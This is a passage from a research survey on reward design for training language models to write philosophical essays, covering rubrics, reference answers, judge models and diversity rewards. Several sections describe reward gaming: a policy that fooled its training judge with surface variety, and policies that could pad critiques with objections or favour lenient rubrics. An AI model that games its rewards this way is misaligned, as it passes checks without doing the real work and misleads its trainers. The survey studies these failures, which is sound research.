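People also disagree about what a theory says. In MoReBench's definition of Benthamite utilitarianism, well-being can mean either happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, though Bentham cared about pleasure and pain. The difference could decide Ana's case. Her dead friend can no longer feel anything, but selling the piano might still frustrate his preference that she keep it.

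Another limitation is that an essay that combines theories, or proposes a new one, has no rubric of its own.

### Scoring with several rubrics

A trainer could instead score each essay with several rubrics, each based on a different theory, and combine the scores. How the trainer combines them matters a great deal. In this made-up example, one essay argues as a committed Kantian and the other tries to appeal to everyone.

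| Essay | Kantian rubric | Utilitarian rubric | Virtue rubric | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If an essay gets a separate rubric score for each ethical theory, the average and the lowest score both favour compromise, so training on either would discourage essays that develop one view in depth. Using the highest score seems better for philosophy, because a good Kantian essay shouldn't have to score well on a utilitarian rubric. But the policy could then settle on whichever theory has the most lenient rubric. Assigning a theory to each prompt would prevent this, but then the policy would never have to choose a position.

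Scoring the same texts with different rubrics shows how far a score depends on the choice of rubric, even if no model is trained on the results. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) rescores responses to MoReBench with the experts' rubrics, revised versions of them, and rubrics written by models.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, judge personal advice by the reader's own values. They measure how well a response fits the reader's ranking of 19 values, such as security and independence, and score its logical quality separately. Keeping those scores separate is a good idea for philosophy too, since in a weighted sum a popular stance could make up for a bad inference. But rewarding a philosophical essay for fitting its reader's values would probably teach the policy to flatter the reader.

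### Judges told to ignore the conclusion

A trainer could also tell the judge to assess the reasoning and ignore the verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried something similar with 590 members of the public, who compared pairs of responses to moral scenarios. The questions did not ask which response had reached the right verdict. Instead, they asked which one did better at

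- identifying the morally important features of the case;
- weighting those features;
- connecting them with reasons;
- combining the reasons into a clear conclusion;
- noticing what further information might matter.

On average, 72% of assessors chose the more popular response, compared with a little over 60% if they had all been guessing. So their judgments were not arbitrary, but not very consistent either.

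The question about weighting is also less neutral than it looks. Someone who thinks promises to the dead matter little will probably say that an essay weighs the considerations badly if it treats Ana's promise as decisive.

It is unclear whether judge models would follow an instruction to ignore an essay's conclusion. When Ji and colleagues told judges to consider the influence of style, the judges' performance barely changed. A trainer could check by having philosophers write equally careful essays for opposite conclusions and comparing the scores the judge gives them. Comparing scores separately for each rubric would keep opposite biases from canceling out.

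### Do some positions deserve lower marks?

Neutrality has a drawback, because some positions are worse than others. If a conclusion is false, every valid argument for it has at least one false premise, so a judge that ignores the conclusion may miss useful evidence about the argument. An essay that says Ana may sell the piano because no promise has ever bound anyone should probably lose marks, even if it is well organized.

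Snoswell and colleagues think that reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, so graders usually can't compare a verdict with a known truth. But they think a verdict should still fall within an acceptable range. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, and only 10 checked whether the judgments were reasonable.

Someone then has to decide what is reasonable. A sensible starting point is MoReBench's rule for reviewers that a rubric shouldn't assume a moral claim many moral philosophers reject. Trainers should ask philosophers about this rather than models, because models seem to be bad at predicting how philosophers disagree.

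Agreement among philosophers isn't a perfect guide to good arguments either. Zeno argued that motion is impossible. Almost nobody accepts his conclusion, but philosophers have learned a great deal from working out where his arguments go wrong. A rubric that required essays to accept that motion exists would have marked him down for his conclusion rather than for the errors in his arguments.

It therefore seems better, where possible, to penalise an essay for failing to answer objections than for the position it takes. The essay claiming that promises never bind anyone would lose marks for not explaining why breaking a promise so often seems wrong, but a brilliant defence of the same claim could still do well.

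## Do reference answers penalise new arguments?

Even reference answers that are neutral about the conclusion can penalise new arguments. If a trainer builds the reward around one essay that defends Ana's promise, an essay that reaches the same conclusion for different reasons can score badly. Simple arithmetic is enough to show how this happens, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in training on philosophical essays, so most of the evidence comes from public debates, research proposals and mathematics.

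### Three ways to use a reference

- A model extracts criteria from the reference, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and a judge model scores rollouts against them.
- A judge model reads the reference next to the rollout and compares the two.
- The reward is the probability that the policy would write the reference text.

Extracted criteria can give the judge information the policy lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues drew rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and their judge sees background text that the policy never sees. Hiding this text seems reasonable for a question about a chemical process, but with an essay, the policy could lose points for not guessing which argument the text used.

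Direct comparison can be even stricter. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, told their judges to discourage extraneous content that goes beyond the reference. In another version, the judge had to pick the text more similar to the reference, and a judge that followed this instruction would treat any original argument as a fault.

For the probability method, the policy first writes some private reasoning z in response to a prompt x. The trainer then calculates how probable the policy finds the reference text y* after that reasoning:

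R = log p(y* | x, z)

The policy's own essay doesn't appear in this formula, so a good essay and a bad one would get the same reward if they followed the same reasoning. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the policy doesn't even need to write an essay during training.

A new argument in the reasoning counts only if it makes the reference more probable. Suppose the reference is a 1,000-token essay that appeals to the interests of Ana's dead friend. With made-up probabilities, the rewards might be:

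| Reasoning before the essay | Typical probability of each reference token | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| About the friend's interests | 0.30 | −1,204 |
| None | 0.28 | −1,273 |
| About Ana's integrity | 0.27 | −1,309 |

The reasoning about integrity may be sound, but it scores worse than no reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero whenever reasoning fails to score better than no reasoning, so this reasoning would earn no reward.

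Using the plain probability of the whole reference instead of its logarithm doesn't help, because in the best case above it would be about 10⁻⁵²³, which is far too small to learn from. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested both rewards on general requests and mathematical proofs, and the plain probability reward largely failed. The log-probability reward worked, but no better than training the model to imitate the references, and the reasoning almost disappeared. One model's reasoning on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9.

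Averaging the token probabilities avoids the tiny numbers, but easy tokens can then dominate the reward, so empty reasoning scores well. *Native Reasoning Models* therefore gives extra weight to tokens that are hard to predict. In a philosophy essay, those probably include tokens where the author says something unexpected, so the extra weight could tie the policy even more closely to one author's ideas.

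### One conclusion, two arguments

Suppose the reference essay argues that people's interests can survive them, as when somebody slanders the dead, and that selling the piano would harm the friend's interests. A model extracts five criteria from it, and the trainer uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues. The policy writes three essays:

- The full interests essay makes the reference's argument and defends it.
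- The bare interests essay asserts that the friend's interests survive, without defending the claim.
- The integrity essay argues that Ana gave her word knowing her friend could never check. If she keeps promises only while somebody can complain, her word was never worth much. This holds even if the dead have no interests.

| Criterion | Weight | Full interests | Bare interests | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
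| Concludes that the promise binds, with a reason | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Appeals to the friend's surviving interests | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Answers the objection that nobody can harm the dead | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| Compares the case with slandering the dead | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Avoids confusing legal and moral duty | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Advantage | | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

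The integrity essay earns 1.9 of the 3.9 points, and training makes the model less likely to write essays like it. It scores lower than an essay that doesn't defend its main claim. It also loses 0.7 points for not answering an objection that doesn't apply to it.

The closest evidence from philosophy comes from an evaluation, not a training run. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave models the premises of arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. A judge compared the answers with reference claims. One reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong. Models often split claims like this into two correct halves, and the judge gave them zero.

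The task was to recover a known argument, so a new one would have deserved no credit. But if matching against a reference can fail a correct answer because it is split in two, it will probably do worse with a different argument for the same conclusion. The references are also limited because a single model wrote them all, and human reviewers removed bad arguments but didn't add missing ones.

### Do judges dislike unfamiliar arguments?

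Removing the reference may not be enough, because a judge can itself favour familiar arguments. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested this with essays from New York Times debates and model-written essays on the same questions. Within each debate, they compared essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays with essays whose main argument was unique.

| Evaluator | Debates favouring shared arguments, human essays | Debates favouring shared arguments, model essays |
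|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, a reward model | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| Judge scoring argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Reward model for creative writing | 59.3% (could be chance) | 61.8% |

The other three evaluators also favoured shared arguments. The argument-quality judge is the most relevant because it used the 15 dimensions from Wachsmuth and colleagues, which include cogency and reasonableness.

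This doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Good points occur to many people, so shared arguments may be better on average, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure the arguments' quality independently. A fairer test for philosophy would have experts match familiar and unfamiliar arguments for quality before a judge scores them.

Reward models may also prefer familiar words and styles. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions about the best and worst things. More common words got higher scores from all ten models for the best thing, and from seven for the worst. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also favour the style of particular language models, but this explained only about 1% of the variation in rankings on average. We can't infer much from either result about how reward models score whole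 arguments.

### Novelty in research proposals

Models that judge research proposals err differently, by finding almost all of them novel. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that models avoid calling an idea "not novel" even when given the related work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), experts used the extremes of the rating scale, while model ratings clustered in its upper middle.

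*IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can tell good proposals from bad ones, using pairs of ideas extracted from accepted and rejected conference papers. Eight general reward models picked the accepted idea between 48% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The best judge model without special training reached 62.8%.

The reward models did much worse on 50 pairs in which a person had written one idea and a language model the other. They agreed with experts only 8% to 41% of the time, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a strong bias towards model-written text. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) similarly found that judge models rated models' research questions as more novel than those written by the papers' authors, while experts preferred the authors' questions.

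Xin and colleagues then trained their own reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs of ideas. Its better version picked the accepted idea 67.8% of the time and agreed with the experts on 98% of the human-versus-model pairs. The training data also included human-versus-model pairs, so IdeaReward may have reached 98% partly by learning to recognise human writing, although the researchers report checking for simple shortcuts.

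They also gave four other evaluators 50 ideas from already public papers. The evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of these ideas as novel. One found the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still called every idea novel. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) likewise found that searching the literature and reasoning for longer did little to stabilise novelty judgments.

These results don't contradict *Argument Collapse*, because a judge can label nearly every argument novel and still prefer the familiar ones. But they do suggest that adding "makes an original argument" to a rubric is risky. The criterion is useless if the judge labels every essay original, and if it labels only some of them original, it may pick the wrong ones.

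### Does training narrow the range of answers?

There is good evidence that training with a reward model can reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 general prompts, using GRPO and a reward model. On a test of variety, the average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it fell from 2.95 to 2.31. The number of different four-word sequences barely changed for the smaller model and rose for the larger one, so anyone checking only the wording would have missed the loss of variety.

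Language models already make a narrow range of arguments before any further training. Kim and colleagues asked five leading models to answer 195 debate questions. Within a debate, 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models defended basic hygiene and criticised the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or the futility of trying to control suburban life.

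These were finished commercial models, so the comparison can't show how much of the narrowing came from reward training. Some claims about uniformity are also overstated. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known paper on the subject and found that much of the apparent uniformity came from comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with people who answered the same question.

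In philosophy, it is clear how reference answers could penalise new arguments, but the size of the effect is unknown. No experiment seems to have used reference essays to train a policy on a philosophical question and counted the distinct arguments it made before and after training.

### Why trainers still want references

References make weak judges more accurate. Shi and colleagues tested 11 judge models on five sets of human preferences. Accuracy averaged 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Agreement between the judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. Two older prompts that supplied the same kind of reference with less guidance reached 74.0% and 74.8%, so much of the benefit came from telling the judge how to use the reference.

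A reference can also expose factual errors. If an essay on Ana's promise credits Kant with a view he never held, a weak judge may miss the error unless it has an accurate account of Kant to check the essay against. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that on factual questions, judge models often didn't follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. This could occasionally keep a bad reference from lowering a new argument's score, but it also means that a good reference may fail to correct the judge's mistakes.

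A sensible compromise would be for the judge to use the reference only to check facts, such as what the prompt says about Ana and what Kant wrote, and not to compare its argument with the essay's. This is untested for essays, and the reference's argument may still influence the judge.

### Several references, open criteria and rival essays

A trainer could collect references that disagree and score each essay against the closest one. If a second reference argued from integrity, the integrity essay could get full marks. But an essay arguing that everyone benefits from a practice of keeping promises to the dead would still match neither reference.

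Models are also likely to leave out the arguments that most need a reference. When Kim and colleagues asked five models for varied essays, the pooled essays included 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one had made. References written by philosophers who disagree with each other would probably work better, but they would cost much more.

Another option is to make the criteria more general. "Appeals to the friend's surviving interests" could become "explains what makes the promise bind", and "answers the objection that nobody can harm the dead" could become "answers the strongest objection to its own argument". If the comparison with slander also becomes "uses an apt comparison" and the weights stay the same, an integrity essay that meets every criterion except the comparison gets 3.6/3.9, or 0.92. The bare interests essay, which explains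 nothing and answers no objection, gets 0.49.

However, open criteria leave much more to the judge. Suppose the criterion is "raises an objection that succeeds", and an essay objects to the promise by saying that nobody can wrong the dead. To decide whether that objection succeeds, the judge has to settle most of the question the essay is about. The criterion allows for new objections, but it also lets the judge's own philosophical views affect the reward.

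Writing-Zero compares rollouts with one another instead of with a fixed reference, so an essay isn't penalised for differing from a text that the trainer chose in advance. (Writing-RL does use outside texts, but it rewards an essay for being better than them, not for resembling them.) The judge's preferences can still penalise new arguments. If a judge picked the familiar argument in 62% of comparisons between equally good essays, and a win earned 1 and a loss −1, an unusual essay would receive an average reward of −0.24 against familiar ones.

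### Paying for variety

Trainers can also reward variety directly. Darling, the method that Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, multiplies each rollout's quality score by its diversity, which is the share of the other rollouts in the group that a trained classifier considers different in meaning:

reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a group contains six essays on the friend's interests, one on Ana's integrity, and one claiming that the piano has a right not to be sold. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven, so its diversity is 2/7. Darling subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

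| Essay | Quality | Advantage from quality alone | Quality × diversity | Advantage with Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six on interests | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Integrity | 0.6 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Rights of the piano | 0.3 | −0.41 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Darling makes the integrity essay more likely, but it also makes the silly essay about the piano's rights slightly more likely and the six good ones less likely. Giving credit for diversity only to essays above a minimum quality would fix this example, provided the judge gave the piano essay a low score. But a good new argument would also lose that credit if the judge wrongly scored it below the minimum.

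Darling did well on both quality and variety. The smaller model averaged 5.49 distinct answers, slightly more than before training. It scored 55.2% on AlpacaEval, a general test that uses a judge model, compared with 48.7% for ordinary GRPO. When a user asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the larger model originally answered "Amazon" in all four tries. After training with Darling, it gave three different suggestions in four tries.

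The gain in variety may be somewhat inflated, because Darling's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the classifier used in the test. A policy that learned to exploit the first could also have got an inflated score from the second.

An experiment in mathematics shows that this danger is real. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a judge model sort correct solutions by approach and rewarded the policy for using rarer ones. They then counted the distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions, using both the training judge and a separate one.

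| Training | Training judge's count | Separate judge's count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| GRPO with a reward for variety (three versions) | 1.66 to 1.79 | 1.43 to 1.50 |

According to the separate judge, the policy used fewer approaches when trained with the variety reward than without it. The policy had learned to write solutions that looked different to the training judge but weren't. Rewards based on wording had a similar weakness. With one of them, 80.6% of the later gain in textual variety came from more varied versions of the same approach. These results come from small models, and the judge-based reward was tested on only one.

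Fixed categories would be harder to game by rewording, if the judge applied them correctly. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards a group of stories for spreading across genres, tones and styles. But if a trainer rewarded a spread of positions on Ana's promise in the same way, the policy would learn to defend each position about equally often, even when the case for it was weak. A new position would also have no category.

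Without fixed categories, somebody has to decide when two arguments are different. An essay about the friend's "interests" and one about his "wishes" may make the same argument in different words. The difference may also matter, since a person can wish for something that does them no good. A classifier that counts every change of wording as a new argument would reward paraphrase, while one that ignores small changes could miss a distinction the argument depends on.

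## Can a judge model tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one?

The best judge models can often tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one, but even strong models sometimes give high marks to objections that experts consider worthless. Most of the evidence comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues built to measure how well models judge arguments on conceptual questions.

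Each item in LMCA pairs a text that argues for a position with a critique that objects to it. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Many of the position texts come from books, and others from blogs, magazines, online forums and students' coursework. Experts rate each critique without being told who wrote it, and usually spend 5 to 15 minutes on a short one.

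The dataset has grown since the first paper, so figures from different dates don't match.

| Version | Positions | Critiques | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper dated September 2025 | 442 | 951 | 1,458 |
| Release described in August 2026 | 560 | 1,461 | 2,140 |

Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the first version. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained models to be risk-averse and used LMCA to test their conceptual reasoning.

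### What the experts rate

Every critique gets seven ratings from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what the critique means |
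| Dead weight | What share of the critique contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have fairly precise meanings. Suppose a position text gives two independent reasons why Ana must keep the piano, her dead friend's interests and her own integrity. Each has a 50% chance of being sufficient, so there is a 75% chance that she must keep it. If the argument from interests turned out to be worthless, that chance would fall by a third, to 50%, so a critique of that argument has a centrality of 1/3.

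If the critique only halves the probability that the argument from interests works, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 1/6, and the chance that Ana is bound also falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%. So the product measures how much of the position the critique refutes.

The main reason for multiplying centrality by strength is that raters often can't separate the two. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a critique that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a very important test, when the test is in fact unimportant. If the critique's target is the claim that approval voting passes every important test, the critique is central but weak. If the target is only the claim that approval voting passes this particular test, the critique is strong but not central. With made-up ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, in either order, the product is 0.09. An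 average would give 0.5, which is far too high for a critique that proves something unimportant.

The same thing happens with real ratings. Four experts rated another critique of approval voting, that it forces people to vote strategically. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but the products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and the overall ratings from 0.27 to 0.35.

The overall rating starts from the product, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Several of the rubric's rules would also make sense in a reward:

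- A critique gets no extra strength for sounding confident. "This is wrong" and "this may not hold" count equally if the reasons are the same.
- An appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject dualism, has a strength of 0.
- Complaining that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" is dead weight unless the critique names them.
- Saying only that the position fails to justify its claims usually earns a strength of 0.

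However, under one rule, adding bad objections to a good one normally leaves the product unchanged, even if 90% of the critique is wrong. This would be risky in training, because a policy trained on the product alone could list every objection it can generate in case one is good. The correctness and overall ratings discourage this, since errors lower both.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position text tries to refute the view that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its argument goes like this:

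1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look factual. Premise 1 is about what somebody believes, and premise 2 is about whether her beliefs are true.

Premise 1 is only a claim about what someone believes, so a person who thinks nothing is morally right or wrong could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. One tempting critique, that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought", is therefore mistaken.

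A better critique is that premise 2 already contains the "ought". If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

Three experts rated both critiques, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, rated the mistaken one.

| Rating | Better critique, experts | Mistaken critique, experts | Mistaken critique, Opus 4 |
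|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 1 |
| Clarity | 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.95 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 wrote that premise 1 is grammatically a description of a belief, which is nearly the whole reason the critique fails. It still concluded that the premise covertly includes moral content. Cooper and colleagues say this was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset but a fairly typical kind of failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Including examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some, but not all, of these failures.

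An error like this would be serious in training. Both critiques are clear, attack the central claim, and use much the same vocabulary. A rubric that rewards a clear and relevant objection to a premise would give them both full marks. They differ only in whether the objection works, which Opus 4 misjudged.

### How well models score

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues measured judges mainly by how well they ranked critiques of the same position. If a judge puts two critiques in the wrong order, its error is the gap between the expert's overall ratings of them. Reversing the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument would give an error of about 1, while reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of 0.02. If the judge ties two critiques, its error is half the gap.

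| Judge model, 2025 | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-120b (compressed version) | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

These models are old, but the results in the lower half of the table still help interpret the training experiments. *Chasing the Tail* used GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and compare the answers, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality when they tested reasoning judges. On philosophical critiques, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b had only about 25% less error than random ratings, compared with just over 50% less for GPT-5. GPT-4o's result was so close to random that the confidence intervals overlap.

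Extended thinking, where a model reasons privately at length before it answers, barely helped. In ten pairs of similar models, the one with extended thinking had lower error in six, higher in three and the same in one, and no difference was larger than 0.015. But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn extended thinking mostly on mathematics and code, and that what they learn doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, Moonshot has less reason to hope that training Kimi K2's critic on checkable problems will improve its subjective judgments.

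Models have improved a lot since then. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests into a single score from 0, for random guessing, to 100:

- LMCA counts for 60%. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.
- ACCoRD counts for 20%. It checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever calls "A and B" more probable than A alone.
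- DTBench counts for 20%. It has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about cases where someone can predict what the model will do or where it interacts with near copies of itself.

On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The researchers estimated the practical maximum at about 91, because experts disagree too much for any model to score much above 85 on LMCA. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA scores to start approaching their maximum about a year later.

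Opus 5's 73.6 combines three tests, so it doesn't directly measure how well the model judges arguments. Even with full marks on the other two tests, Opus 5 would need at least 56 on LMCA to reach that total, and the researchers say the best LMCA score is still well below 85. DTBench contributes little to the differences between leading models, since Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of its questions correctly. DTBench answers are also easier to check than arguments, because every question has a correct answer.

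LMCA can also test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a judge model rates it after reading the rubric and the experts' ratings of earlier critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues report that the judge's ratings are fairly accurate. This method is already close to a reward and needs only a few expert ratings per position. But it might be risky to show a judge three conventional objections to Ana's promise and then ask it to rate an unconventional one.

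### Debate speeches, short arguments and moral verdicts

Judge models look better on debate speeches, but the task is easier. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Some models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse, but a larger model could also do poorly, as OpenAI's o3 did.

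Much of this agreement may come from recognising whether an expert or a machine wrote the speech. Expert debaters wrote 152 of the speeches, and automated systems produced the rest. One of those systems was GPT-2, a 2019 model whose long texts often wander, so a judge can rank an expert debater above it without assessing either argument carefully.

A judge whose rankings are similar to the annotators' can still give very different scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, close to the annotators' average, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average. GRPO cancels out uniform harshness, but a judge that is harsh only towards some kinds of writing can change which rollouts training favours.

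Five strong judge models rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. Sternlicht and colleagues take this as a sign that models may write such speeches as well as people do, or better. That may be right, but in tests on research proposals and academic prose, judge models preferred writing by models even where experts preferred writing by people.

The results are weaker on short arguments. Ocampo and colleagues found that their best model matched crowdworkers' choices only about 53% of the time. They also used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a ranking of 1,271 arguments. The best model's scores correlated with the crowdworkers' at 0.47 for logic, 0.48 for rhetoric and 0.47 for dialectic. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so agreement between crowdworkers is unknown, and some of the shortfall may come from unreliable crowdworker judgments.

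Two of the tested models show why raw agreement is a poor measure. Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B mostly chose whichever argument came second. The crowdworkers also happened to choose the second argument fairly often, so the models appeared to agree with them moderately. But the models' rankings of the arguments had about zero correlation with the crowdworkers' rankings.

| Dataset | What the judge reads | Whose ratings it has to match |
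|---|---|---|
| LMCA | A position and a critique of it | One to six experts on conceptual questions |
| Debate speeches | A speech of about 600 words | 15 experienced annotators |
| Short arguments | Two arguments on the same topic | One crowdworker per pair |

LMCA is by far the closest to philosophy, partly because its raters had to decide whether an objection succeeds. The question about debate speeches covers persuasion and organisation as well as logic, and a speech could be a good opening for its side even if its argument has a gap.

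A judge model can also question the writer before the argument is scored. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models give verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. A judge model identified the type of argument behind each verdict and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For example, if an essay compared selling Ana's piano with slandering the dead, the judge would ask whether the two cases are alike in the way that matters. Two judge models then scored whether the claims in the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient.

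The questions depend on the argument the writer chose, so a Kantian and a utilitarian can both do well. Failures were associated with hedging, not length. This is reassuring because a judge that simply rewarded caveats or long answers would probably have produced a different pattern.

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, but they could have made the same mistakes. Both might have accepted the objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise, for example. If failures are rare, high agreement can also arise by chance. Two judges that each failed a random 5% of defences would agree 90.5% of the time.

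### When authorship gives the quality away

LMCA has a problem like the one with GPT-2's speeches. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while their own long critiques, written in a distinctive style, are almost always strong. They suspect that a judge could do well on the dataset just by noticing such differences. These differences could also sway the experts, because it's often obvious that a model wrote a critique even when the screen doesn't show who wrote it.

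Suppose models wrote half of the critiques and people wrote the other half. Experts' ratings average 0.2 for the models' critiques and 0.5 for the people's, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. A judge that gave every model's critique 0.2 and every person's critique 0.5 would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the experts' ratings, or an LMCA score of about 45, without considering any of the arguments.

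A judge that only recognises authorship would be useless in training, because the model being trained writes every rollout and the judge would give them all the same reward. The most useful test for a trainer would therefore be how well a judge ranks critiques of the same position written by the same model, which would be stronger evidence than a high score on the whole dataset.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

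In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported an attempt to improve a judge by training it on LMCA's ratings. The researchers started from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Instead of letting it write out its reasoning, they asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 and looked at the probability p(d) that the model gave to each digit d. The judge's rating is the average

rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

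If the model gives a 50% chance to 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8, the rating is the weighted average, 6.7. The same text always gets the same rating, so a trainer doesn't have to average several runs. Ties would also be rarer than with whole-number scores. Skipping the reasoning raised the untrained model's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

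This design also suits the data, which contains plenty of ratings but few explanations of them. For each critique, the training target is a bell curve over the ten digits:

target(d) ∝ exp(−(d − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ is the expert's rating on the 0-to-9 scale and σ sets the width of the curve. With μ = 6 and σ = 1, the target gives 40% to 6, 24% each to 5 and 7, and about 5% each to 4 and 8. Training therefore penalizes a small error much less than a large one, which makes sense because the experts are unsure of their ratings. If the target were only the average, the model could match an average of 4.5 by giving 50% each to 0 and 9.

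The researchers trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and made three passes through each training set. Training reduced the error on the test critiques in all five splits, closing on average about half of the gap between the untrained model and Opus 4.8. The trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

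Longer training helped further in the one case where they tried it, even though it used only 262 critiques instead of 343.

| Judge | Error, English | Error, Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes through the training set | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Training on only a few hundred rated critiques halved the error, which suggests that the model could already recognise much of what makes a critique good and mainly needed to learn what the experts wanted.

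Most of the improvement came from critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless, with ratings of 0.1 or less. These are the figures for one of the five test sets:

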